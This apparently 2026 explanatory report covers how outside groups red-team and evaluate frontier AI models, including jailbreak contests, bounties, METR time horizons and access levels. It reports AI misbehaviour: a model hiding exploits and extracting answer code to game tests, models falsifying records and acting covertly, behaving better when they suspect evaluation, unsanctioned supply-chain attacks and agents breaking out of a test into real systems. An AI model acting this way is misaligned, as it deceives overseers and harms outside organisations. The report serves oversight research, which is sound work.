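Invited experts are best at finding serious weaknesses that take sustained work and inside knowledge to uncover. In a six-hour attack on GPT-5.5, for example, UK AISI developed a jailbreak that, according to The Decoder, worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted over several steps. UK AISI also reports that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. But a small team can pursue only a few ideas, and its members may know little about harms outside their own fields.

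Open competitions bring in many more people. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a contest against AI agents with a prize fund of $171,800. It used 44 simulated workplaces and 22 models, whose names the organisers hid from the contestants. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), their report on the contest, counts almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Software judged each entry first, and human experts handled appeals that needed closer review.

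Every model failed repeatedly, and contestants elicited every type of prohibited behaviour on the list. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded, but the average success rate was 12.7 per cent for user sessions, in which a contestant could try more than once. Attacks hidden in material that an agent read, such as a web page, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed directly to it. Attacks that worked on the stronger models often worked on the weaker ones too. More capable models were not reliably safer, which suggests that developers can't count on general progress to solve the problem.

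With so many contestants and models, the organisers could compare products and see which weaknesses they shared. They kept 4,700 of the attacks as a benchmark, which Anthropic has since included in a system card. However, contestants pursued goals the organisers set, and the prizes partly rewarded speed and the number of successes. Few people would spend the month on one difficult attack that might never work, or report a harm that wasn't on the list. The tools were also simulated, so the contest couldn't show whether a company's other defences would have stopped the damage.

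A bounty is better for attracting effort to one precisely defined failure. In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five biological safety questions without triggering its moderation. Testing was to run from 28 April to 27 July, with only the desktop version of Codex in scope, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), written on the day of the announcement. OpenAI called the programme public, but its conditions, quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, limited it to researchers selected by invitation and application.

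A bounty's terms limit what it can reveal. If nobody had won, that would have been little evidence about ChatGPT on the web, which was out of scope, or about an attacker willing to write a separate prompt for each question. Smaller awards for partial successes reduce this problem, but testers still have most reason to pursue the main prize. Bounties also break the rule that an evaluator's payment should not depend on the result. This is less troubling than in an audit, because the money rewards people for finding faults. Bounties can continue after a model is released. Anthropic lists a bounty programme among its continuing protections for models that require its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

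Automated attacks can cover far more variations than people can. In one part of its testing of Astra, OpenAI used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 23 years. This excludes the computing used by the attacking software. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours for the GPT-5.6 models, but the two figures may not cover the same share of the work, so they don't show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

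The four outside organisations that tested Astra found no qualifying jailbreak, but this doesn't show that machines are better than people at finding jailbreaks. Much of OpenAI's internal testing relied on the model's chain of thought and confidential safeguard policies. The outside testers had less information. With their "grey-box" access, they could see at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. They may also have attacked a version that OpenAI had already repaired.

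Outside groups also use automation. UK AISI's red team sent thousands of automated prompts to one unnamed system before it gave prohibited information, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such software is well suited to retesting each new checkpoint, but someone must first define what counts as a success, so it would probably not have detected GPT-4o imitating a user's voice.

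### How much a clean result proves

Suppose that a red team makes 300 attempts to get prohibited help from Larch, and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of success, *p*, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 1 per cent. If the true success rate were higher, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. The team can therefore report a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

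The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But a rate of 1 per cent would still mean about 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, and a popular product could easily face that many. To reduce the bound to one in a million, the team would need about 3 million failed attempts in a row, which is more than all the attempts in the Gray Swan contest.

Real attackers make matters worse because they adapt. After a refusal, a skilled attacker changes approach, so the chance of success on the 200th attempt depends on the first 199. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it and share it, and if it is a universal jailbreak, it will also work for many other requests. Larch's next 10,000 attempts might then include thousands of successes, even though the first 300 all failed.

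The 300 attempts may also provide less evidence than 300 independent attempts would. If the team tried a hundred small variations on each of three ideas, and the variations tended to fail together, the evidence is closer to that from three attempts. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will resemble the testers. A bound based on attempts by ordinary users is weak evidence of how often a specialist with a month to work would succeed.

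One solution is to measure how well a model withstands a determined attacker. In one of OpenAI's tests, attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts. Gray Swan similarly estimated the chance that at least one of 15 hidden-instruction attacks would succeed in a given scenario. The average was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an average can hide a serious weakness. Astra's figure would be the same if each attempt had about a 0.6 per cent chance of success in every scenario, or if attacks always succeeded in about one scenario in twelve and never in the others. In the second case, an attacker who found a weak scenario would succeed every time.

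### How long safeguards hold out

UK AISI often reports how much expert time it needs to defeat a model's safeguards. Expert time is a better measure than a success rate when attackers learn as they go, because it includes the time they spend on failed attempts and changes of approach. It also gives a rough idea of which attackers the safeguards might deter.

In 2024, basic attacks produced harmful answers from four models in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when the institute's researchers repeated the attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other. According to Computer Weekly, the time needed rose from minutes to several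 hours.

The 40-fold figure applies only to some kinds of malicious request and to the models with the strongest safeguards. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of UK AISI's red team said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. He attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment rather than more capable models, which fits the results of the Gray Swan contest. A developer that reports only its best-protected category could therefore make the whole product seem much safer than it is.

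Tests in 2026 suggest that several hours is still often enough to jailbreak a model. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing GPT-5.6 up to its launch in July. It developed some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The institute had extensive grey-box access, so an ordinary user would probably need longer.

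These times don't form a clear trend, because the testers' access, tools and targets changed from one model to the next. UK AISI's staff have also become more practised, so safeguards could have grown stronger even if the time stayed at six hours. However, only the first attacker needs that long. If that person publishes a universal jailbreak, anyone can copy it in minutes until the developer finds out and blocks it.

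## How do outside groups measure what a model can do and tends to do?

Red-teaming tests a model's safeguards. Capability evaluations measure what the model could do without those safeguards, and alignment evaluations measure how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. METR's three-week study of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, is a good example of how an evaluator starts with a feared outcome and reaches a verdict.

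### Threats, tasks and human times

METR began with the outcomes it wanted to rule out. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it investigated whether GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, mislead its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or replicate itself and survive beyond human control. METR explained the tenfold threshold in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it tested by the same method that November. A speed-up that large would require almost full automation, because if people still spend a tenth of the original time checking the model's code, the work can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the model writes.

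Nobody can safely stage these outcomes, so METR measured how well models complete long software tasks without help, an ability all of the outcomes would depend on. Its suite had 170 tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to a day or more. The longest include building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game. The tasks cover cybersecurity, general programming, and research problems in which the model has to run its own experiments.

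Skilled people made timed attempts at the same tasks, with the same instructions and scoring program. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29 per cent of the tasks in a later version of the suite had no usable human time, so an expert's estimate was used instead.

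METR checked its elicitation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in several ways. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit up to then, and found little benefit beyond 5 million. When it replaced its own testing software with OpenAI's Codex, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to less than an hour, though the two tests did not use exactly the same tasks. METR also read the records of failed attempts, because some tasks were faulty. When it removed seven faulty tasks, the estimated horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

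### The 50 per cent time horizon

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model will complete a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is one half. Each halving of the task length multiplies the odds of success by e to the power *b*.

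METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. Suppose *b* is 0.6. A 34-minute task is about a quarter as long as the horizon, so log₂(*h*/*t*) is about 2 and the probability of success is about 77 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so *b* · log₂(*h*/*t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The task must then be about a fifth as long as the horizon, or 28 minutes. METR's own estimate of GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 26 minutes.

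The horizon refers to how long a person would need for a task, and the model may take far less time. The model can also complete some tasks longer than the horizon and fail some shorter ones. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks but fail more than a fifth of half-hour ones. Such a model could be useful to someone who checks its work, but relying on it without checking could be dangerous.

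The estimate is also imprecise. OpenAI's system card gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 65 to 270 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-measured GPT-5 with 228 tasks and new testing software, and its estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The model had not changed, so the increase came mostly from the choice of tasks and chance. The enlarged suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them.

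Two months later, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate fell to 9 hours when METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this improved the model's record. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and moved its midpoint towards longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced the estimate to about 7 hours.

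Nguyen and Fithian object that equal multiples of human time don't represent equal gains in ability. When they estimated the relationship between task length and difficulty from the data, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. But their result makes the 80 per cent horizons of models like GPT-5 less trustworthy, because GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes falls in the range where task length is a poor guide to difficulty.

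### From a score to a verdict

METR also considered whether GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose, known as sandbagging. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's chain of thought in some tests, and a monitor built on another OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked 789 runs without finding clear evidence of sandbagging. METR's staff read some of the reasoning and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach accordingly. In one run, the model correctly identified the task as METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge. METR has published that task, so the model may have encountered it in training.

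METR found that a later monitor, built on GPT-5, caught 79 per cent of artificial examples of sandbagging. That rate is useful across hundreds of runs, but a model that was good at hiding its intentions might sandbag in ways that don't resemble the artificial examples, and the monitor could miss them.

Some of the evidence had to come from OpenAI, because testing a finished model can't reveal everything about its training. METR used a new checklist to ask for assurances that the company had not suppressed relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve the results. METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the checklist increased its confidence in the measurements. But when METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it acknowledged that it had assumed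 OpenAI's statements were true and had not independently verified them.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of causing any of the outcomes METR feared. It thought this would still be true after another improvement as large as the one from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5. METR wanted that margin because internal use or theft of a model's weights could cause harm before any pre-release test begins.

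Studies of real work also supported the verdict. In a randomised trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when METR allowed them to use AI. On a small set of tasks from that trial, an AI agent often wrote code that passed every automated test but very rarely passed a human review. METR therefore treats a time horizon as a rough upper limit on practical usefulness. That was reasonable in 2025, but evidence from early-2025 tools becomes less relevant with each new model.

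The margins can shrink quickly. In November 2025, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and argued that even 20 hours would be too short to pose the dangers it was considering. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, close to what METR had called an aggressive extrapolation, although the model came from a different company and METR measured it on the enlarged suite.

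### When the model cheats

METR's method came under much greater strain with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

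| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has a defect. If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. If it discards those attempts, it loses all its data for several long tasks, which reveal the most about a strong model. If it counts them as successes, it gives the model credit for finding a loophole, a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so the two larger figures are also extrapolations far beyond the evidence. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

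Scoring rules affected Sol's estimated time horizon much more than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. Sol's highest estimate is more than twenty times its lowest. When METR disqualified GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 14 cheating runs, that model's horizon fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. Even under METR's strict rule, Sol's confidence interval extends well past the 20 hours that METR had treated as safe seven months earlier.

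METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends less on METR's own measurement than its conclusion about GPT-5 did. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in February that its enlarged task suite was nearly saturated. Longer tasks would help, but evaluators also have to close the loopholes. METR has continued to test new models, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

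### Deception and evaluation awareness

METR's study of Sol focused on capability, whereas Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for covert and deceptive actions in more than 180 simulated environments. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for o3. Apollo designed the situations to provoke deception, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary users would encounter it.

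In one set of tests, Apollo put GPT-5 under pressure to falsify records. With no special goal, the model was usually honest. When given the goal of keeping an aircraft in service, it took the covert action 3.4 per cent of the time. When the instructions made that goal its only measure of success, the rate rose to 20.7 per cent, and the model often cited that wording as its justification. An overall rate of 4 per cent therefore depends heavily on how many test scenarios include strong instructions. A company that gives its agents blunt commercial targets might see much more deception than the average.

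The helpful-only version of GPT-5 behaved deceptively in 28 per cent of runs, a higher rate than the released model's. This suggests that some of the released model's honesty depends on training that the helpful-only version lacks. A developer whose staff use such a version internally can't assume that the released model's rate applies to it.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes a low rate of bad behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Suppose Larch, the invented model, deceives its users in 10 per cent of cases when it believes a situation is real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, evaluators will observe deception in only 1 per cent of runs. They would get the same result from a model that never recognises tests and deceives users 1 per cent of the time. More tests of the same kind would make the figure more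 precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

A model's chain of thought can show whether it suspects it is being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what a typical evaluation looks like or what a grader would want. It did so less often in runs where it took covert action, as one would expect if it behaves better when it suspects a test. But this is only a correlation, and the scenarios that seemed most realistic may also have been more likely to elicit covert action for other reasons. GPT-5 also often schemed after considering that it might be in a test. And a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so evaluators won't know to discount the result.

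Data from real use provides a partial check on test results. In conversations representative of ordinary traffic, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's. Apollo's artificial scenarios and OpenAI's monitor measured different things, but both showed the rate falling by about half. That makes it less likely that the improvement in Apollo's tests occurs only during testing. However, OpenAI collected and analysed the traffic data itself, and most outside evaluators have no comparable data.

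A lower rate of misbehaviour can also be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated overtly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether training had worked or had taught the model to hide its misbehaviour.

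### Biology and expert judgement

On SecureBio's longer tasks, which included designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot, the safeguarded version of GPT-5 refused every prompt. The helpful-only version scored 0.15 on the robot task, below the human baseline of 0.22. On a virology design task, it performed almost the same as the helpful-only o3.

GPT-5 scored 41.4 per cent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which uses shorter questions. Human experts scored 22.6 per cent on questions chosen to suit their individual knowledge.

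A helpful-only model doesn't always show the most a model can do. On four of SecureBio's five sets of short questions, the helpful-only GPT-5 scored lower than the safeguarded version, by more than ten percentage points on one set. The two versions were dated about two weeks apart, which may explain some of the difference, and the extra training that removes refusals may also damage other skills. Evaluators should therefore report both scores where the safeguarded model answers.

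Test scores don't measure how much a model would help a beginner. SecureBio's staff questioned GPT-5 by hand about selected hazardous topics and related each answer to the steps in OpenAI's analysis of how someone might build a weapon. OpenAI's separate panel of biologists had a similar purpose. An expert can tell whether the model solves the step where a real project would fail or only repeats what is in a textbook. But experts may forget how much they know and overestimate what a novice could do with the same advice. A trial in which novices worked with and without the model would measure this help more directly, although it would cost more and could not safely use the most dangerous materials.

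Experts can also compare models blind. OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement try to plan violent attacks with GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 the safer of the two in 65 per cent of comparisons. Hiding the models' identities reduces bias in favour of the newer product, but the comparison shows only which model was safer, and both could still be too helpful to an attacker.

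OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

### Hacking ability and unsanctioned attacks

In 2025, the security company Pattern Labs tested GPT-5's hacking ability. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges and 8 of 14 medium ones, but none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

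UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 in 2026 were more worrying. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. It also completed all 32 steps of a simulated break-in to a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and only one other model had completed them before. The two successes show that the model can do it, but ten attempts are too few to show how reliably. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate from about 3 to 56 per cent would be consistent with the result.

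UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack compromises software or a service that other organisations rely on, so the damage can spread well beyond the first target. The result reflects both the model's ability to mount such an attack and its tendency to do so without authorisation.

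The rate in a simulation depends on the scenario, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness could also distort this result in the opposite direction from Apollo's, because a model that recognises a simulation may conclude that an attack would harm nobody and be more willing to try it. That possibility is weak reassurance, because two months earlier OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and breached Hugging Face's real systems.

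### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's publicly available models with their internal evaluations, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to support misuse. It also tested whether the models were able to undermine safety evaluations and human oversight. The tests used simulated situations with some of the safeguards around the models switched off.

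According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but several were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, including o4-mini, more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. o4-mini's results differed with the type of test because a model can resist tricks and still agree too readily to a plain request.

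OpenAI (2025) said that the exchange supported accountable and transparent evaluation, while Anthropic hoped it would help to establish best practices, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. However, the exercise could not influence whether any of the models were released, because customers were already using them. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy. Some safeguards were also disabled for the tests, so the results reflected the underlying models more than the products people used. Each company chose its own tests, knowing that its rival would publish a report on its models the same day. That might have encouraged thoroughness, but it also gave both companies a reason to soften their criticism.

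## How much access and time do evaluators need, and what are the risks of giving it?

METR's conclusions about GPT-5 relied partly on what OpenAI told it, because METR could test the model but couldn't inspect its training. Other evaluators face similar limits. The conclusions they can defend depend on how much of the model they may use, what the developer tells them and how long they have. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe access in terms of these three factors and combine them into three levels, AL1 to AL3.

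### The three access levels

With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the output. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see or control some of the process that produces the output, such as the probability the model assigns to each token. With white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. The evaluator can also use gradients, which measure how small changes to the model would alter its output.

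A developer might share information about the training data, the settings and tools the model will be used with, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. A cautious developer might only confirm that its internal results don't contradict the evaluator's, as OpenAI has done for METR, while a more open one might share full test reports and transcripts.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
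|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, and the option to switch off filters | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | AL1 plus grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities, sampling controls, responses of the safety filters | AL1 plus deployment settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
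| AL3 | AL2 plus white-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator defines, full access to the filters | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds, and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator far more access than a paying customer gets. Suppose an evaluator has AL1 access to Larch, the invented model, and the helpful-only version breaks into a simulated company network in 6 of 20 attempts. The evaluator can claim that Larch is able to do this, but not that Larch has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. This is because the trigger could be almost any phrase, and the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of them.

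With AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune Larch on solved examples of a task. If Larch still fails at similar tasks, the evaluator can claim that the failures probably reflect a lack of ability rather than a refusal or a poor prompt. The evaluator still can't claim that Larch would be as honest in real use as it was in the tests, because Larch may recognise a test without mentioning it in the chain of thought.

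AL3 would let the evaluator look for a pattern in Larch's activations that accompanies test recognition, suppress that pattern and see whether Larch behaves worse. If it does, the evaluator could claim that test recognition accounted for some of Larch's good behaviour. But the evaluator couldn't claim that the developer's staff obey the rules on who may use Larch, because it would only have read those rules, and checking compliance requires a company audit.

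Deeper access can also save time. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely Larch is to give a particular ten-token harmful answer, and Larch assigns each token in turn a probability of 0.4. The whole answer has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can calculate this from a single run, while one who sees only the output would need nearly 30,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer once. However, the calculation covers only one wording, and Larch might give the same harmful advice in thousands of other ways.

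Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 for a model that is much more capable than the last. They would reserve AL3 for the largest advances, or for when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

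### The case for looking inside

The argument that queries alone are not enough comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, who later helped to write the taxonomy, and colleagues. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Google-supported RUSI report, summarises the reasoning. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choice of inputs biases what they find. They may also misjudge why a model gave a particular answer. If Larch refuses a question about anthrax, for example, the cause could be its training, a filter or its standing instructions, and the refusal might look the same in each case.

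Evaluation awareness has made the argument for deeper access more pressing. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. When they removed the model's speculation about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such speculation, in a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are better evidence that it affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

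A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5 per cent of cases that the model suspected a test but did not say so. It mentioned the possibility in 0.8 per cent. An outsider who could read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases.

Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations. It also wants outsiders to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested if the developer's own testers can. More generally, Apollo wants outsiders to have the same kinds of access as internal evaluators, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need a particular kind or that an alternative would work as well.

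The evidence is stronger for some of these requests than for others. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer could allow without revealing any activations. The evidence on activations came from a developer studying its own model, and a signal that seems to indicate "this is a test" might also respond to something else. If Larch breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so whether or not it knew about the test. Apollo's claim that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness affects the results of every black-box test is therefore too strong for successful attacks. Access to internals matters most when an evaluator wants to report that a model did not misbehave.

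### How long evaluators have had

The taxonomy's 20 business days match the period that the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Few documented tests have lasted nearly that long. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen lists the testing periods disclosed in system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked it. Other accounts confirm several of the entries.

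| Model and release date | Evaluator | Period | Document giving the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card. METR says it received access a week before release. |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | System card gives 15 days, METR's report three weeks |
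| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | A week or less | System card and Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | System card |
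| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | One week | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card and SecureBio |

The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI counted working days. METR's work on GPT-5 took just as long, and METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release. The list omits tests of undisclosed length, so it may not represent usual practice.

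METR had one of the longest periods in the table to test o3, but it still complained in its report that the work took "only three weeks". TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had tried the model only with simple supporting software and expected more elicitation to produce better scores. METR's scores were therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. It had the same problem in 2024, when it had OpenAI's o1-preview for six days and could not confidently set an upper limit on what the model could do.

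In a short test, evaluators mostly have to use the tasks and software they already have. With more time, they can write new tasks for the model, fix the ones that fail, and repeat runs to reduce the effect of chance on the results. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was better than giving a verdict it couldn't defend, but the public learned little from Apollo about the model.

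SecureBio did a lot of testing in its eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. It ran four sets of knowledge questions, a refusal test and two sets of longer tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. GPT-5.5 outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test. However, SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, so it could not say whether the safeguards would stop a highly motivated user.

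SecureBio's evaluation was limited by the version of the model it received as well as by time. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filter, but the model itself still refused most attempts at many of the protein-design tasks, leaving too few answers to judge. A helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, would have helped more than another week. Because the filter was off, SecureBio also couldn't tell how often the finished product would refuse harmful requests. To measure both ability and protection, it would have needed a helpful-only version and another with every safeguard switched on.

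Access to records is also of limited use without time to read them. After the Hugging Face breach, outside investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The investigators had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One investigator said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

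Longer tests also have drawbacks. The developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators and may have to delay the release. If it keeps training the model in the meantime, the results of even a careful four-week test may be out of date by the time it ends.

### Testing an early checkpoint

Evaluators often test an early checkpoint because the final one isn't ready. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for example. When the British and American government institutes published their joint test of OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that an updated version might produce different findings. (US AISI is now US CAISI.)

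An early checkpoint can look either safer or more dangerous than the model customers receive. Further training may add abilities, as it seems to have done for GPT-4 before launch, so a low score on an early checkpoint can give false reassurance. New safeguards may block attacks that worked earlier, which would make an alarming report out of date. A late change could also weaken a safeguard that had passed its test.

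Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty by using the early checkpoint to prepare their methods and then repeating the most important tests on the final one. If Larch's scores hardly change, the earlier results probably still apply, at least for abilities the repeated tests cover. If the scores change a lot, the evaluator needs more time. The evaluator also has to know which version it has. SecureBio tested several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Readers have to trust that this description was correct and that OpenAI changed nothing important afterwards.

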